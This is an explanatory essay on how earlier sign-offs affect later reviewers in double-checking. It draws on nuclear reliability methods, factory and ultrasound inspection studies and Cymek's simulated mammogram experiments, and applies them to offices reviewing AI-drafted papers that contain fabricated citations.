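# Sequential and blind parallel review: how earlier sign-offs influence later reviewers

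## What a second review adds, and when it adds little

Many organisations have more than one person check work before they accept it. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, a second nurse recalculates a drug dose, and a manager countersigns a report that a colleague has already approved. Psychologists who study the practice call it human redundancy. Reviewers may work in turn or at the same time, and later reviewers may or may not know what earlier ones decided. Offices that must approve work drafted with AI systems now face the same choices.

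Suppose an official uses an AI system to draft a policy paper with sixty references, one of which is to a journal article that doesn't exist. The paper needs two approvals. A team leader reads it, finds nothing wrong and signs it, and then it goes to a director.

In an open sequential review, reviewers work one after another and each sees the earlier verdicts, as when a director sees the team leader's signature before reading the paper. In a blind sequential review, they still take turns, but the office withholds the earlier verdicts from each reviewer until they have recorded their own. In a blind parallel review, both reviewers receive the paper at the same time and neither sees the other's verdict.

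A sequential review can easily stop being blind. If rejected papers go straight back to their authors, the director knows that every paper received has passed the first review, even if the cover sheet doesn't say so. A blind sequential review therefore has to send the director the rejected papers too.

### Two independent reviewers

The usual argument for a second reviewer is a short piece of probability. Call p the chance that one reviewer finds a given fault, so that 1 − p is the chance of missing it. If the reviewers are independent, meaning that a miss by one leaves the other's chances unchanged, both miss the fault with probability (1 − p)², and the pair finds it with probability

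1 − (1 − p)².

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates how many faults successive reviewers find if each catches 70% of those still present. Two reviewers find 91% of the faults, and a third would raise the total to 97.3%. For example, if there are 1,000 faults, the team leader finds 700 and the director finds 210 of the remaining 300, so 90 get through.

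All of this depends on the reviews being independent, and Cymek adds that people doing the same task redundantly rarely are in practice. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have the same problem. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections*, a web page on inspection statistics, rejects the common claim that doing a 90% reliable inspection twice makes it 99% reliable, because the calculation treats two inspections of the same part as unrelated events. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US military handbook on the reliability of such inspections, says that analysts almost always assume independence but seldom state the assumption. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections* that the assumption can fail when an inspector who repeats an inspection is influenced by the earlier result.

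The argument in the handbook and the web page doesn't support their further conclusion that repeated inspection can't improve detection at all. In their example of a barrel of red and green apples, when several inspectors agree that one apple is red, their agreement adds no information about the share of red apples in the barrel. That is a sound point about sample size, and it matters to someone estimating how good an inspection method is. But the director has to decide whether this one paper contains a false reference, and a second reader helps with that by finding even a few of the faults that the first one missed.

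### The conditional detection rate

How much the second reader adds comes down to one number, the conditional detection rate: of the faults that the first reviewer missed, the share that the second reviewer finds. Call it c. The pair then finds

p + (1 − p) × c

of all faults. Independence is the special case in which c equals p. Suppose instead that the director finds only 35% of what the team leader missed. The pair now finds 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.35, or 80.5%. Out of 1,000 faults 195 get through, more than twice the 90 expected under independence. The director in this example may be just as good a reader as the team leader, since c counts only the faults that have already beaten someone.

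The 35% comes from a method for analysing human error in nuclear power plants. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the levels as a weighted average. Once the first action has failed, the chance that the next one fails is a weighted average of its ordinary failure rate and 1, which represents certain failure. The weight on certain failure is zero at zero dependence, 1/20 at low, 1/7 at moderate, 1/2 at high and 1 at complete dependence. If the second reviewer ordinarily misses 30% of faults, high dependence gives (1 + 0.3)/2, so they miss 65% of the faults the first reviewer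 missed and find 35%. Two such reviewers would together find about 90% of all faults at low dependence and 88% at moderate dependence. At complete dependence they would find 70%, the same as one reviewer alone.

These weights are conventions. Yang and Park note that they never had a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them for over four decades although the handbook itself includes a call for better values. Swain and Guttmann recommended assuming high dependence between successive checkers and allowing no credit for a third checker on a routine task, but they had no direct studies of repeated checks inside a plant. The 35% figure illustrates how much dependence can matter and is not an estimate for any particular office.

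Two reviews can also be dependent when neither reviewer influences the other. Imagine that half the faults in a set of papers are easy, so that any reviewer finds 95% of them, and half are hard, so that any reviewer finds 45%. The average is still 70%. Two reviewers then work with no contact. Most of what the first one misses is hard, so the second finds only about 49% of it, and the pair finds about 85% of all faults, where the simple formula gives 91%. Hiding verdicts can't raise that figure, because neither reviewer saw the other's verdict. It can be raised by choosing a second reviewer who is good at finding the faults the first tends to miss, and c may then even exceed p.

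### Whose verdict counts

Finding a fault matters only if it changes what happens to the paper, which depends on how the office combines the two verdicts. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two rules for choosing among good and bad projects in organisations. In what they call a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project, so either can reject it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project fails only if both reject it. Many review systems instead use arbitration, in which a third reviewer or a discussion settles disagreements.

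Reviewers who catch faults also raise false alarms, meaning they reject some sound papers. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% false-alarm rate along with the 70% detection rate, each faulty paper contains one fault, and reviewers judge independently. If either reviewer can reject a paper, a sound paper passes both reviews with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The reviewers wrongly reject the other 9.75% of sound papers. The same calculation works for the other decision rules.

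| Rule | Faulty papers stopped | Sound papers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70% | 5% |
| Either can reject | 91% | 9.75% |
| Both must reject | 49% | 0.25% |
| Arbitration by a third reviewer with the same rates | 78.4% | about 0.7% |

An office that adds a second reviewer but releases a paper unless both object will stop fewer faulty papers than one reviewer would alone. In this calculation, arbitration stops more faulty papers than a lone reviewer and rejects fewer sound ones, but it requires a third reading for 42% of the faulty papers and 9.5% of the sound ones. It can't catch the 9% of faulty papers that both reviewers pass, because the arbitrator sees only papers on which they disagree. If the director tends to follow the team leader, there will be fewer disagreements to arbitrate.

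False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose ten papers in a thousand are faulty, and one reviewer stops seven of them along with about 50 sound papers. A second reviewer who can also reject papers would stop roughly two more faulty papers and 47 more sound ones.

For Sah and Stiglitz, the value of a second review depends on what an organisation should do with split decisions. If releasing the papers on which reviewers disagree does more good than harm overall, the office should release them, and a second reading of a paper that the team leader has approved can't change the outcome. If releasing them does more harm, the second reading has value. With one paper in ten faulty and the rates above, about two thirds of the split papers are sound, so stopping them is worthwhile once the harm from releasing a faulty paper is more than about twice the benefit of releasing a sound one. The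 case for a second review is stronger when faults are more common or more harmful.

Their basic model takes each reviewer's accuracy as fixed, whatever the other has decided. Real reviewers are less steady than that.

### Why the second reviewer finds less

Anchoring is the influence that a value or verdict has on the judgement of someone who has already seen it. Swain and Guttmann don't use the word, but they describe a very similar effect, in which a checker who trusts the operator expects the work to be right and often misses an error in plain view. In one of their cases, an operator who changes a valve hangs a tag on it, and the checker is later likely to check only that the tag is there. They put the chance of missing a valve that has not moved all the way at one half, compared with one in ten for ordinary checking with a written list. The team leader's signature can have the same effect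 on the director as the tag has on the checker. Hiding the signature removes this influence, but the director may still read less carefully out of respect for the team leader.

An earlier approval and an earlier alarm influence a later reviewer differently. An approval points to no particular page, and it lowers the director's expectation of finding a fault anywhere in the paper. An alarm usually points to a specific place. Cymek observes that radiologists and baggage screeners mark the suspicious spot, so a second reader can quickly verify the mark and may give less attention to the unmarked areas. (An alarm that names no place leaves the second reader to check everything.) So a query about page 12 may help the director dismiss a false alarm there but make a fault on page 30 easier to miss, and an office that hides earlier verdicts loses that help as well as avoiding the harm.

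Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. According to Cymek, it grows when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when the contributions duplicate one another. Double checking duplicates contributions by design. Hiding the team leader's verdict from the director can't remove the cause of loafing, since the director still knows that someone else is reading the paper, but it may keep the director from learning how reliable the team leader is. Laboratory studies of double checking have found loafing under some designs and not under others. People can also work harder when they share a task, for instance to make up for a weak partner. Swain and Guttmann expect a supervisor who checks a novice to take extra care, so they halve the estimated error rate.

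The team leader may slacken too, knowing that a director will follow. If c stays at 35%, the pair still does better than one reviewer at full effort unless the team leader's detection rate falls from 70% to below 54%. Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that this slackening makes one reviewer better than two, and they knew of no case where it had in the work they covered.

Inspection studies have found that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Sequential review can make this worse for the last reviewer. Suppose ten papers in a thousand are faulty, and the team leader sends back seven of them, along with about 50 sound ones by mistake. The director then gets about 940 papers, of which three are faulty. Swain and Guttmann predicted that later checkers would expect to find nothing and would see the job as make-work. Hiding the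 team leader's verdicts does not make faults more common, but sending on the rejected papers as well at least gives the director the same mix the team leader had. Airports address the problem more directly by inserting fake threat images into X-ray scans, so that screeners see targets more often.

A shared blind spot is a fault that all the reviewers miss for the same reason, whether or not they see one another's verdicts. Two officials may rely on the same summary, or both may trust the reference list without checking it, and for such faults c drops to zero. Fabricated citations seem to be an example. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes an analysis by the company GPTZero, which found at least 100 of them in 51 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where at least three reviewers evaluate each submission. GPTZero was promoting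 its own citation checker at the time, and its count excludes any fabrications that reviewers caught, so it doesn't give a detection rate.

Governments have had the same trouble. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* cites a civil rights group's finding that AI had invented at least six of the draft's 67 sources. The minister promised consequences for those responsible for quality assurance as well as those who wrote the draft.

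CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes how a fake reference got into a paper by Maxim Topaz, a Columbia nursing professor who later led an audit of such references in medical papers. He said an AI app he was using to polish the paper had inserted a citation to a study that did not exist, and that the citation passed several layers of peer review before one editor noticed it. If none of the earlier reviewers looked the reference up, hiding their verdicts from one another would have made no difference, but asking one of them to look up every reference might have.

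## Factory inspection in successive stages

Factories often inspect the same goods more than once, because a check after each production stage keeps people from doing more work on a faulty part. Checks also cost money, so engineers have built models for deciding where on a production line to put them. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* describes one that minimizes the cost per good unit accepted by the customer. It covers inspectors whose error rates are steady and those whose rates vary.

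Manufacturers also repeat an inspection when they don't trust a single one. Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker observed in *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) that reinspection is often the last means of raising the quality of what leaves the factory. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming called "200 percent inspection" less reliable than 100 percent inspection, because each inspector depends on the other to do the job (quoted in Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo, *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors*, 2025). His claim is stronger than most of the evidence supports, although second inspectors do often find less than the simple formula predicts.

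### Microchips at IBM

Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, measured how many flaws a single inspector misses. They worked at IBM and studied one of the many visual inspection stages that its integrated-circuit chips went through. Inspectors looked through a microscope for chips that worked electrically but had visible flaws, such as mechanical damage or two features that touched when they shouldn't. Nine inspectors with at least six months' experience each made 792 judgements, at their normal pace of a few seconds per chip. About 18% of the chips had flaws. The inspectors accepted 23% of the flawed chips and rejected 2% of the sound ones.

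Some flaws were much harder to find than others. The inspectors missed about 6% of chips with too little clearance at the edge, but 56% of those with touching or narrowed features. If two inspectors missed flaws independently, both would miss about 0.4% of the first kind and 31% of the second. A second stage would therefore receive mostly the hard flaws, as in the earlier example of easy and hard faults in papers.

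More time helped a little. When the same inspectors spent one and a half to three times as long on each chip, they missed about 17% of the flawed ones, with little difference across that range. When they worked at double speed, they missed 30%.

When the inspectors saw the same chips again, each repeated 97% of her own judgements on average. All nine agreed on 79% of the chips. If they had erred at random at their average rates, they would have agreed on just under 70%. Schoonard and colleagues concluded that the inspectors agreed too often to assume that a second inspector's misses are independent of the first's. For some kinds of flaw, most misses occurred on a few chips, while for others they were spread across many.

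*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* separates chance misses from misses that are likely to happen again on a second look. In the experiment, 22 people searched for the letter T among Ls and saw every display twice, and some of the Ts had low contrast. The repeated misses were due to the target, not the display around it. A second reader can catch many of the chance misses, but a false reference that looks plausible may get past both readers.

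The IBM study covered a single stage. The researchers didn't pass a batch from one inspector to the next with the rejects removed, so the study can't show what happens when flaws become scarcer along the line.

### Fewer faults at each stage

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and the first inspector finds and removes 40 of them (80%). With no false alarms, the second inspector receives 960 items, of which 10 are faulty. The fault rate is therefore 5% for the first inspector and about 1% for the second.

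| Second inspector's detection rate | Faults found at second stage | Faults left | Found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 96% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 90% |

If the second inspector's detection rate drops to 50%, two and a half times as many faults reach the customer. The second stage still halves the number of faults that would otherwise get through, so it may well be worth having. But the second inspector has to examine 192 items for each fault found, compared with 25 for the first.

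Inspection engineers use the term "fault-rate effect" for the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Drury and colleagues identify it as the limit on what reinspection can achieve. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rayed bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

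The 50% in the table is therefore an assumption, and it is harsher than that experiment suggests. Other laboratory results are closer to 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer. Targets can be much rarer in real work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1% for cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

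Giving people less to search at a time doesn't seem to help them find rare targets. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split the search in two, across space or time, and people still missed too many targets. Giving a reviewer half a paper at a time might not help either, because the faults would be just as rare.

People who search for rare targets seem to change in two ways. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of work on baggage screening, describes how they become less willing to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer real threats. They also look at fewer objects before deciding that a bag is safe. A manager may be able to correct the first change by altering what the inspector gains or loses by each decision, but that won't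 help with a fault the inspector never looked at.

### The two-inspector problem

Drury and colleagues modelled each inspector with signal detection theory, which treats inspection as a judgement about uncertain evidence. Every item gives the inspector some impression of faultiness. Faulty items usually give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so the inspector has to set a threshold and reject any item whose impression exceeds it. A stricter threshold catches more faults but also rejects more sound items.

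The theory also gives the best place for the line. The inspector should reject an item when the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty item than from a sound one by at least this factor:

(share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (cost of rejecting a sound item ÷ cost of passing a faulty one).

When faults become rarer, the first ratio grows, and the inspector should demand stronger evidence before rejecting an item. Suppose an inspector finds 80% of faults and rejects 2% of sound items, which is close to the IBM figures, and impressions of sound and faulty items follow bell curves of equal width. If the fault rate falls from 5% to 1%, the costs stay the same, and the inspector moves the line exactly as the formula recommends, this inspector will find only about 61% of faults and reject fewer than 0.5% of sound items. The inspector still sees as well and looks as carefully as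 before, so part of the fault-rate effect could be a sensible response to rarity.

A factory could keep the second inspector at 80% by penalizing missed faults about five times as heavily. In the batch of 960 items, the inspector would then find about two more faults but reject 19 sound items instead of about four. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does.

Drury and colleagues call the full set of such rewards and costs the payoff matrix. They used a computer program to choose the best matrix for each inspector, then compared ways of combining two inspectors. As expected, two inspectors did better than one, and better inspectors made a better system. Surprisingly, the method of combining them changed the system's performance by only 5 to 10%. The inspectors' conservatism had even less effect. (In signal detection research, conservatism usually means that people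 move the line less far than they should.) The best choice of strategy also stayed the same when the quality of the incoming goods changed, provided the payoffs were right for each inspector.

This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which two reviewers stopped 91% of faulty papers if either could reject and 49% if both had to. In that calculation, the reviewers kept the same standards under both rules. Suppose they instead adjust their standards so that the pair rejects 5% of sound papers under either rule. They should then object more readily when both must reject than when either can. With the same ability as before, and independent judgements, the pair stops about 83% of faulty papers if either can reject and about 85% if both must. One reviewer who rejects 5% of sound papers stops 70% of faulty ones.

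The small effect in Drury and colleagues' work therefore depends on inspectors having the right incentives. It comes from a model, and real inspectors may never adjust their standards. An office that changes its decision rule without telling reviewers to adjust them should expect something closer to the gap between 91% and 49%.

### Planting known faults

If people miss faults because faults are rare, one remedy is to make them more common. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

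Having two people search together didn't improve detection of rare targets, but this doesn't tell us how they would do if each finished a search separately before anyone compared their answers. Making people respond more slowly didn't help either, although the IBM inspectors had done somewhat better with more time. Flaws were common in the IBM batches, which may explain the difference. Having people search for a mix of common and rare targets also didn't help. If the same holds for documents, planting spelling mistakes in a paper won't help anyone find a false reference.

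In the factory example, 10 of the 960 items at the second stage are faulty. To bring the fault rate back to 5%, the factory would have to add 40 items with known faults, the same number the first inspector removed. It could get the same fault rate by leaving those 40 in the batch and keeping the first inspector's verdicts secret.

The factory can also use planted faults to test the second inspector, by counting how many the inspector finds. The result will probably overstate how well the inspector finds real faults, because the ten real faults have already got past one person and the planted ones, which haven't, are likely to be easier to find. The factory must then recover every planted item that the inspector passes, which is 20 of the 40 at a detection rate of 50%. An office that planted false references in policy papers would likewise need a reliable way to remove them.

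Hiring a second reader may work at least as well as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, over double screening.

A much simpler method did well in the laboratory. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants pointed out the item that looked most like a target in every display, even if it had no target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This sharply reduced the prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each, and it required no training. A director could similarly be asked to name the least convincing reference in every paper. The experiments didn't involve reading documents, but the method takes very little effort to try.

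### Checking an ultrasound report

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* points out that inspectors must stay alert even though most parts have no flaws. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) tested whether inspectors make less effort when someone else does the same job.

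Countries and industries differ a good deal in how separate they keep the two inspections. German nuclear safety rules require the plant owner's inspector and an authorised inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests independently. In practice, neither sees the other's results until both have finished, and they then discuss them until they largely agree. Experts told Bertović that plants do not always follow this fully, and that Sweden's nuclear industry has no official requirement for a second inspection. In other industries, a supervisor often checks only the report sheet. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find anything another inspector had missed.

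Bertović's first experiment tested whether first inspectors perform differently when they expect someone to inspect after them. She gave 29 people, mostly trainees, 20 ultrasonic images of a component for a copper canister that would hold spent nuclear fuel. They had to find and measure 37 indications, or signs of possible flaws. Everyone did the task twice, once after reading that they were working alone and once after reading that a partner would do the task after them. Bertović found no significant difference between the two conditions. In both, participants missed about one indication on average and measured five or six wrongly.

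This is fairly weak evidence against loafing by the first inspector. People who find nearly everything have little room to get worse. The participants also did both rounds in one session of up to two hours, and Bertović thinks they may have approached both the same way.

In the second experiment, an open sequential review, 55 participants each received the same images and had to check a report that supposedly came from an earlier inspector. The report contained 13 errors: three missing indications, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Some participants also read that this inspector had long experience. Bertović expected them to trust the report more and work less, but they did no worse than the others. The claim of experience seems to have had little effect because the errors were easy to notice. Most participants rated their own work above their predecessor's.

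The checkers had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the report they started from. Bertović interprets this as social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner. The comparison can't establish that, because no group did the same checking without a partner, and anyone who carefully read a report with 13 errors would probably improve it. The experiment does show that people who can see an earlier verdict can still correct it when the first inspector is visibly fallible.

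The checkers were less successful with the measurements, finishing on average with as many wrong as the report contained. The people in the first experiment, who measured the same indications from scratch, got fewer wrong. Different people took part in the two experiments, so I wouldn't rely on the comparison, but anchoring on the reported sizes would produce that pattern.

Bertović acknowledges that a more reliable predecessor might have changed the result. She cites an earlier study by Conte and Jacobs in which people checking transcripts made more errors when they believed that they were working with a reliable partner or system. A good first inspector is a harder test of the second, because the second sees a long run of correct work before the first error. (Cymek's laboratory experiments in Berlin vary whether the second person sees the first verdict at all.)

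### Blind inspection in an Italian fashion workshop

Franceschini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino describe a small company in northern Italy that sews luxury garments worth tens of thousands of euros each. Several inspectors, usually three to five, examine the same sample of garments from each batch without knowing what the others decided. If the sample contains too many defective garments, the company inspects the rest of the batch.

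The researchers call these inspections parallel, but the garments can pass from one inspector to the next, so the review is often blind and sequential. Each inspector sees the whole sample, including garments a colleague has rejected. The company also holds each inspector responsible for their own verdicts, which answers Deming's complaint about divided responsibility. It can see which inspectors judge differently from the others and need training.

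In *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) calculated how likely a batch is to pass under different rules for combining the verdicts of inspectors who sometimes make mistakes. Majority rule worked well even when error rates were moderate or high. Requiring unanimous approval rejected far too many good batches unless errors were very rare.

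For example, suppose the company examines ten perfect garments and fails the batch if two or more are judged defective, and each inspector wrongly rejects 5% of sound garments. With one inspector, this perfect batch would fail about 9% of the time. With three independent inspectors, it would fail about 43% of the time if all three must approve each garment, and about 0.2% of the time if a majority decides. However, the majority rule misses more real defects than the unanimous rule, as arbitration did in the earlier comparison of decision rules.

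The order in which the company combines the verdicts can also change the outcome. For example, three inspectors might check a batch of three garments under a rule that one defective garment fails the batch, and each might object to a different garment. If each inspector first judges the whole batch, all three fail it. If they first vote on each garment, every garment passes by two votes to one, so the batch passes. Franceschini and colleagues work through several such conflicts and recommend measuring how far inspectors agree before relying on any rule for combining their verdicts. When agreement is low, they advise further investigation and training instead of a forced decision.

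Maisano and colleagues assume that the company knows each inspector's error rates and that the inspectors judge independently. The inspectors at IBM agreed too closely to have judged independently.

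## Laboratory double checks with the first verdict shown or hidden

Bertović's checkers received a report with 13 errors, so they had good reason to check carefully. A second checker has less reason to do so when the first one is good. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) gave people a routine error-checking task. People who checked a document after a highly reliable first checker spent less time on it and missed more errors. That didn't happen when the first checker was less reliable.

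Conte and Jacobs qualified the traditional engineering view that more backups mean more safety, arguing that a person's effort also depends on how reliable the rest of the system seems. They found that a backup arrangement can increase or reduce people's accountability, and that accountability can make people slower and more accurate.

Checking less after a reliable colleague is partly sensible, because fewer faults are left to find. Suppose the team leader finds 90% of faults and the director, relying on that, finds only 35% of the rest. Together they find 93.5%. A weak team leader who finds 50%, followed by a careful director who finds 70% of the rest, gives only 85%. But if the good team leader has a bad day and finds only 50%, and the director still finds only 35% of the rest, together they find 67.5%, less than the 70% a careful director would find alone.

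If the director has worked with the team leader for years and already knows how good they are, blind review might do little to reduce the kind of loafing that Conte and Jacobs found.

### Quality control alongside other work

Cymek and Manzey (2022), in *Sequential human redundancy*, tested whether seeing the first person's results affects the second person. Participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control, which they did alone or as the first or second member of a pair. One experiment used blind sequential review, and the other used open sequential review, in which second inspectors received the ratings of a highly reliable partner.

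According to Cymek's summary in the 2024 paper, neither inspector made less effort than people working alone when the ratings stayed hidden. When second inspectors could see the ratings, they checked substantially less and had lower detection rates. They didn't put the effort they saved into the other work that was theirs alone. First inspectors kept up their effort in both experiments.

Even so, the pairs in both experiments checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone. The open second check was worth having, although it added less than it could have.

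This is the clearest laboratory evidence that seeing an earlier verdict can reduce a second reviewer's effort. A director with a dozen other papers waiting is in much the same position as these participants. But the partner in the open experiment was highly reliable, so the second inspector had good reason to trust the first, and the result may not hold when the first inspector is only average.

### Searching simulated mammograms

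Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Volunteers in Berlin searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a sign of cancer. Some also contained the letter F, which stood for similar-looking harmless tissue.

Each screen showed four images because a radiologist usually sees four views per woman. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small sharpening tool over them with the mouse to make out any letters, so the program could record how much of each image a person uncovered and how long they spent on it. Earlier studies of double reading in mammography had no such direct measure of effort. If a second reader finds few cancers, researchers can't tell from the count whether the reader searched less or searched just as hard without success.

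The frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, or nine seconds per image. Participants could take as long as they liked but were instructed to keep pink frames to a minimum.

Everyone searched the same 320 images in the same order. Only 32 images contained targets, because Cymek wanted to imitate how rare targets are in screening work. There were 36 targets, nine in each block of 80 images.

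In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone, about 20 as first inspectors and about 20 as second inspectors. The members of a pair logged in together, and the second inspector then waited about eight minutes for the first folder of images to arrive. An icon flashed from time to time to suggest that the two computers were exchanging files, but they weren't connected. Cymek later scored each pair by combining the records of a first and a second inspector and counting a target as found if either had marked it.

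### When neither inspector saw the other's marks

In the first experiment, both members of a pair learned from the instructions that their partner wouldn't see their marks and that only their joint result would count. Cymek expected both of them to loaf, but neither did. All three groups uncovered between 87% and 90% of the image area on average, and their search times were similar. The groups all got faster during the session, from about 8.8 seconds per image in the first block to 6.9 in the last.

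People working alone found 3.58 of the nine targets per block on average, or 40%. First inspectors found 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Together, the two inspectors in a pair found 6.38, or 71%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about three over the whole session compared with 1.6 for a person working alone.

Cymek points out that the pairs did slightly better than two independent people would. If two people each find 40% of the targets independently, together they should find about 64%. This comparison slightly favors the pairs, because the first and second inspectors happened to do better than the people working alone. Two independent inspectors with their rates, 50% and 46%, should together find about 73%.

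On average, first inspectors missed about 4.5 targets per block, and second inspectors found about 1.9 of those, which gives an estimated conditional detection rate of about 42%. This is slightly below the 46% of all targets that second inspectors found. The two people in a pair had no contact with each other, so influence can't explain the gap. Some targets may have been harder for everyone, as with the easy and hard faults in the earlier example, or the gap may be due to chance.

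Knowing that someone else was doing the same job didn't alone make people put in less effort, which is encouraging for blind sequential review. But the partners were strangers who were equally inexperienced and knew nothing about each other's ability, while most people who approve papers in an office know their colleagues far better.

### When the second inspector saw accurate marks

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw red squares around the places that their partner had supposedly marked, and they could remove these marks or add their own. Cymek had scripted the marks. For three blocks the script marked every target and nothing else. In the fourth block it marked nothing, as if a dependable colleague had become tired or distracted, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

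The first inspectors were real people searching unmarked images, and they knew that their partner would see their marks.

| Open experiment, averages | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 7.62 s | 8.89 s | 7.02 s |
| Image area uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |
| Targets found in the last block, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |

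Second inspectors spent 21% less time per image than first inspectors, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. They also spent 8% less time than people working alone, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment didn't establish loafing.

About two thirds of the gap between the first and second inspectors comes from the first inspectors searching longer than people working alone. That increase also narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests that people may work harder when they know the next person will see what they've done. If so, a team leader whose notes go to the director may read more carefully than one whose notes stay sealed, which would be an advantage of open review.

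Cymek sized the experiment to detect large differences between groups, so with about 20 people in each, it could easily have missed a small amount of loafing.

The second inspectors' shorter searches did little measurable harm in the last block. After three blocks of perfect marks, they found 3.05 of the nine targets, against 3.21 for people working alone. They also maintained or slightly increased the area they uncovered, while the other two groups uncovered less as they went on. Cymek thinks the second inspectors probably reacted to the missing marks.

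The lapse in the experiment was unusually easy to notice because the script went from marking about nine targets in every 80 images to marking none. A tired team leader would be more likely to miss a few faults while still finding others, and the director would see a normal-looking set of comments. A partial lapse like this might be harder to notice and so do more damage.

### Fewer false alarms

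Second inspectors differed most clearly from people working alone in false alarms, raising about a quarter as many. They uncovered almost as much of the images, so the more likely explanation is that they wanted stronger evidence before marking anything. This caution made sense for three blocks, because the script had already marked every target and any mark they added would be wrong.

A director who sees a thorough set of comments might do the same and raise only the queries that seem certain. That would save the authors some needless work, but it would also let through faults that the team leader had missed and that looked only slightly odd, such as a reference with a plausible title in a journal that doesn't quite fit.

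Despite the second inspectors' caution, the pairs raised more false alarms on average than the pairs in the blind experiment (4.28 compared with 3.00), because the first inspectors had raised so many. In practice, an open review might reduce that total, since the second inspector can remove a mistaken mark. The experiment couldn't test this because the scripted partner never made one.

### Neither design won

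In the last block, pairs found about 70% of the targets in the blind experiment and 67% in the open one, a difference of roughly a quarter of one target out of nine. Cymek concluded that neither approach was clearly better for the team as a whole. The comparison is also weak because Cymek ran the two designs as separate experiments with different volunteers.

Another problem with the 67% is that Cymek combined the targets that real first inspectors found with those that second inspectors found after seeing the script's marks instead of the first inspectors' own. In a real open review, the second inspectors would have seen about four correct marks in the last block, along with an occasional false one, and might have searched differently. The figure is better evidence of how second inspectors cope when a trusted partner suddenly fails than of how well an open pair works.

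Real first inspectors were also much less reliable than the script, finding about 45% of the targets. Cymek suggests that second inspectors might work harder after a partner this unreliable, and recommends testing this. That would fit with Conte and Jacobs, who found less checking only after a reliable predecessor. For the same reason, Cymek suggests open review for training new screeners. A trainee who follows a fairly good but imperfect inspector would see plenty of correctly marked targets and would also learn that looking again reveals missed ones.

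All three groups in the open experiment gave the same average rating, 5.89 out of 7, when asked after the session whether they had put maximum effort into the search. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are doing their best will therefore probably hear that they are. Second inspectors agreed somewhat less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12), although this difference also narrowly missed significance. Cymek takes the difference as a sign that people may reduce their effort deliberately. If they do, instructions and incentives have a better chance of changing how hard they work.

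Cymek's main suggestion is that second inspectors cut back so much more in Cymek and Manzey's open experiment because other tasks were competing for their attention. The form of the alarms might have led one to expect the opposite result, since the chemical alarms didn't show which measurement was wrong, while the mammogram marks showed exactly where to look. But the two sets of experiments differed in several ways, so we can't conclude that workload was the cause. For an office, the cautious assumption is that a busy director will rely on the team leader's verdict more than one with time to spare.

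### Pairs who work at the same time

Several experiments on people who supervise automatic systems suggest that having both people work at once doesn't fully solve the problems with double checking, even though neither then has the other's verdict to rely on.

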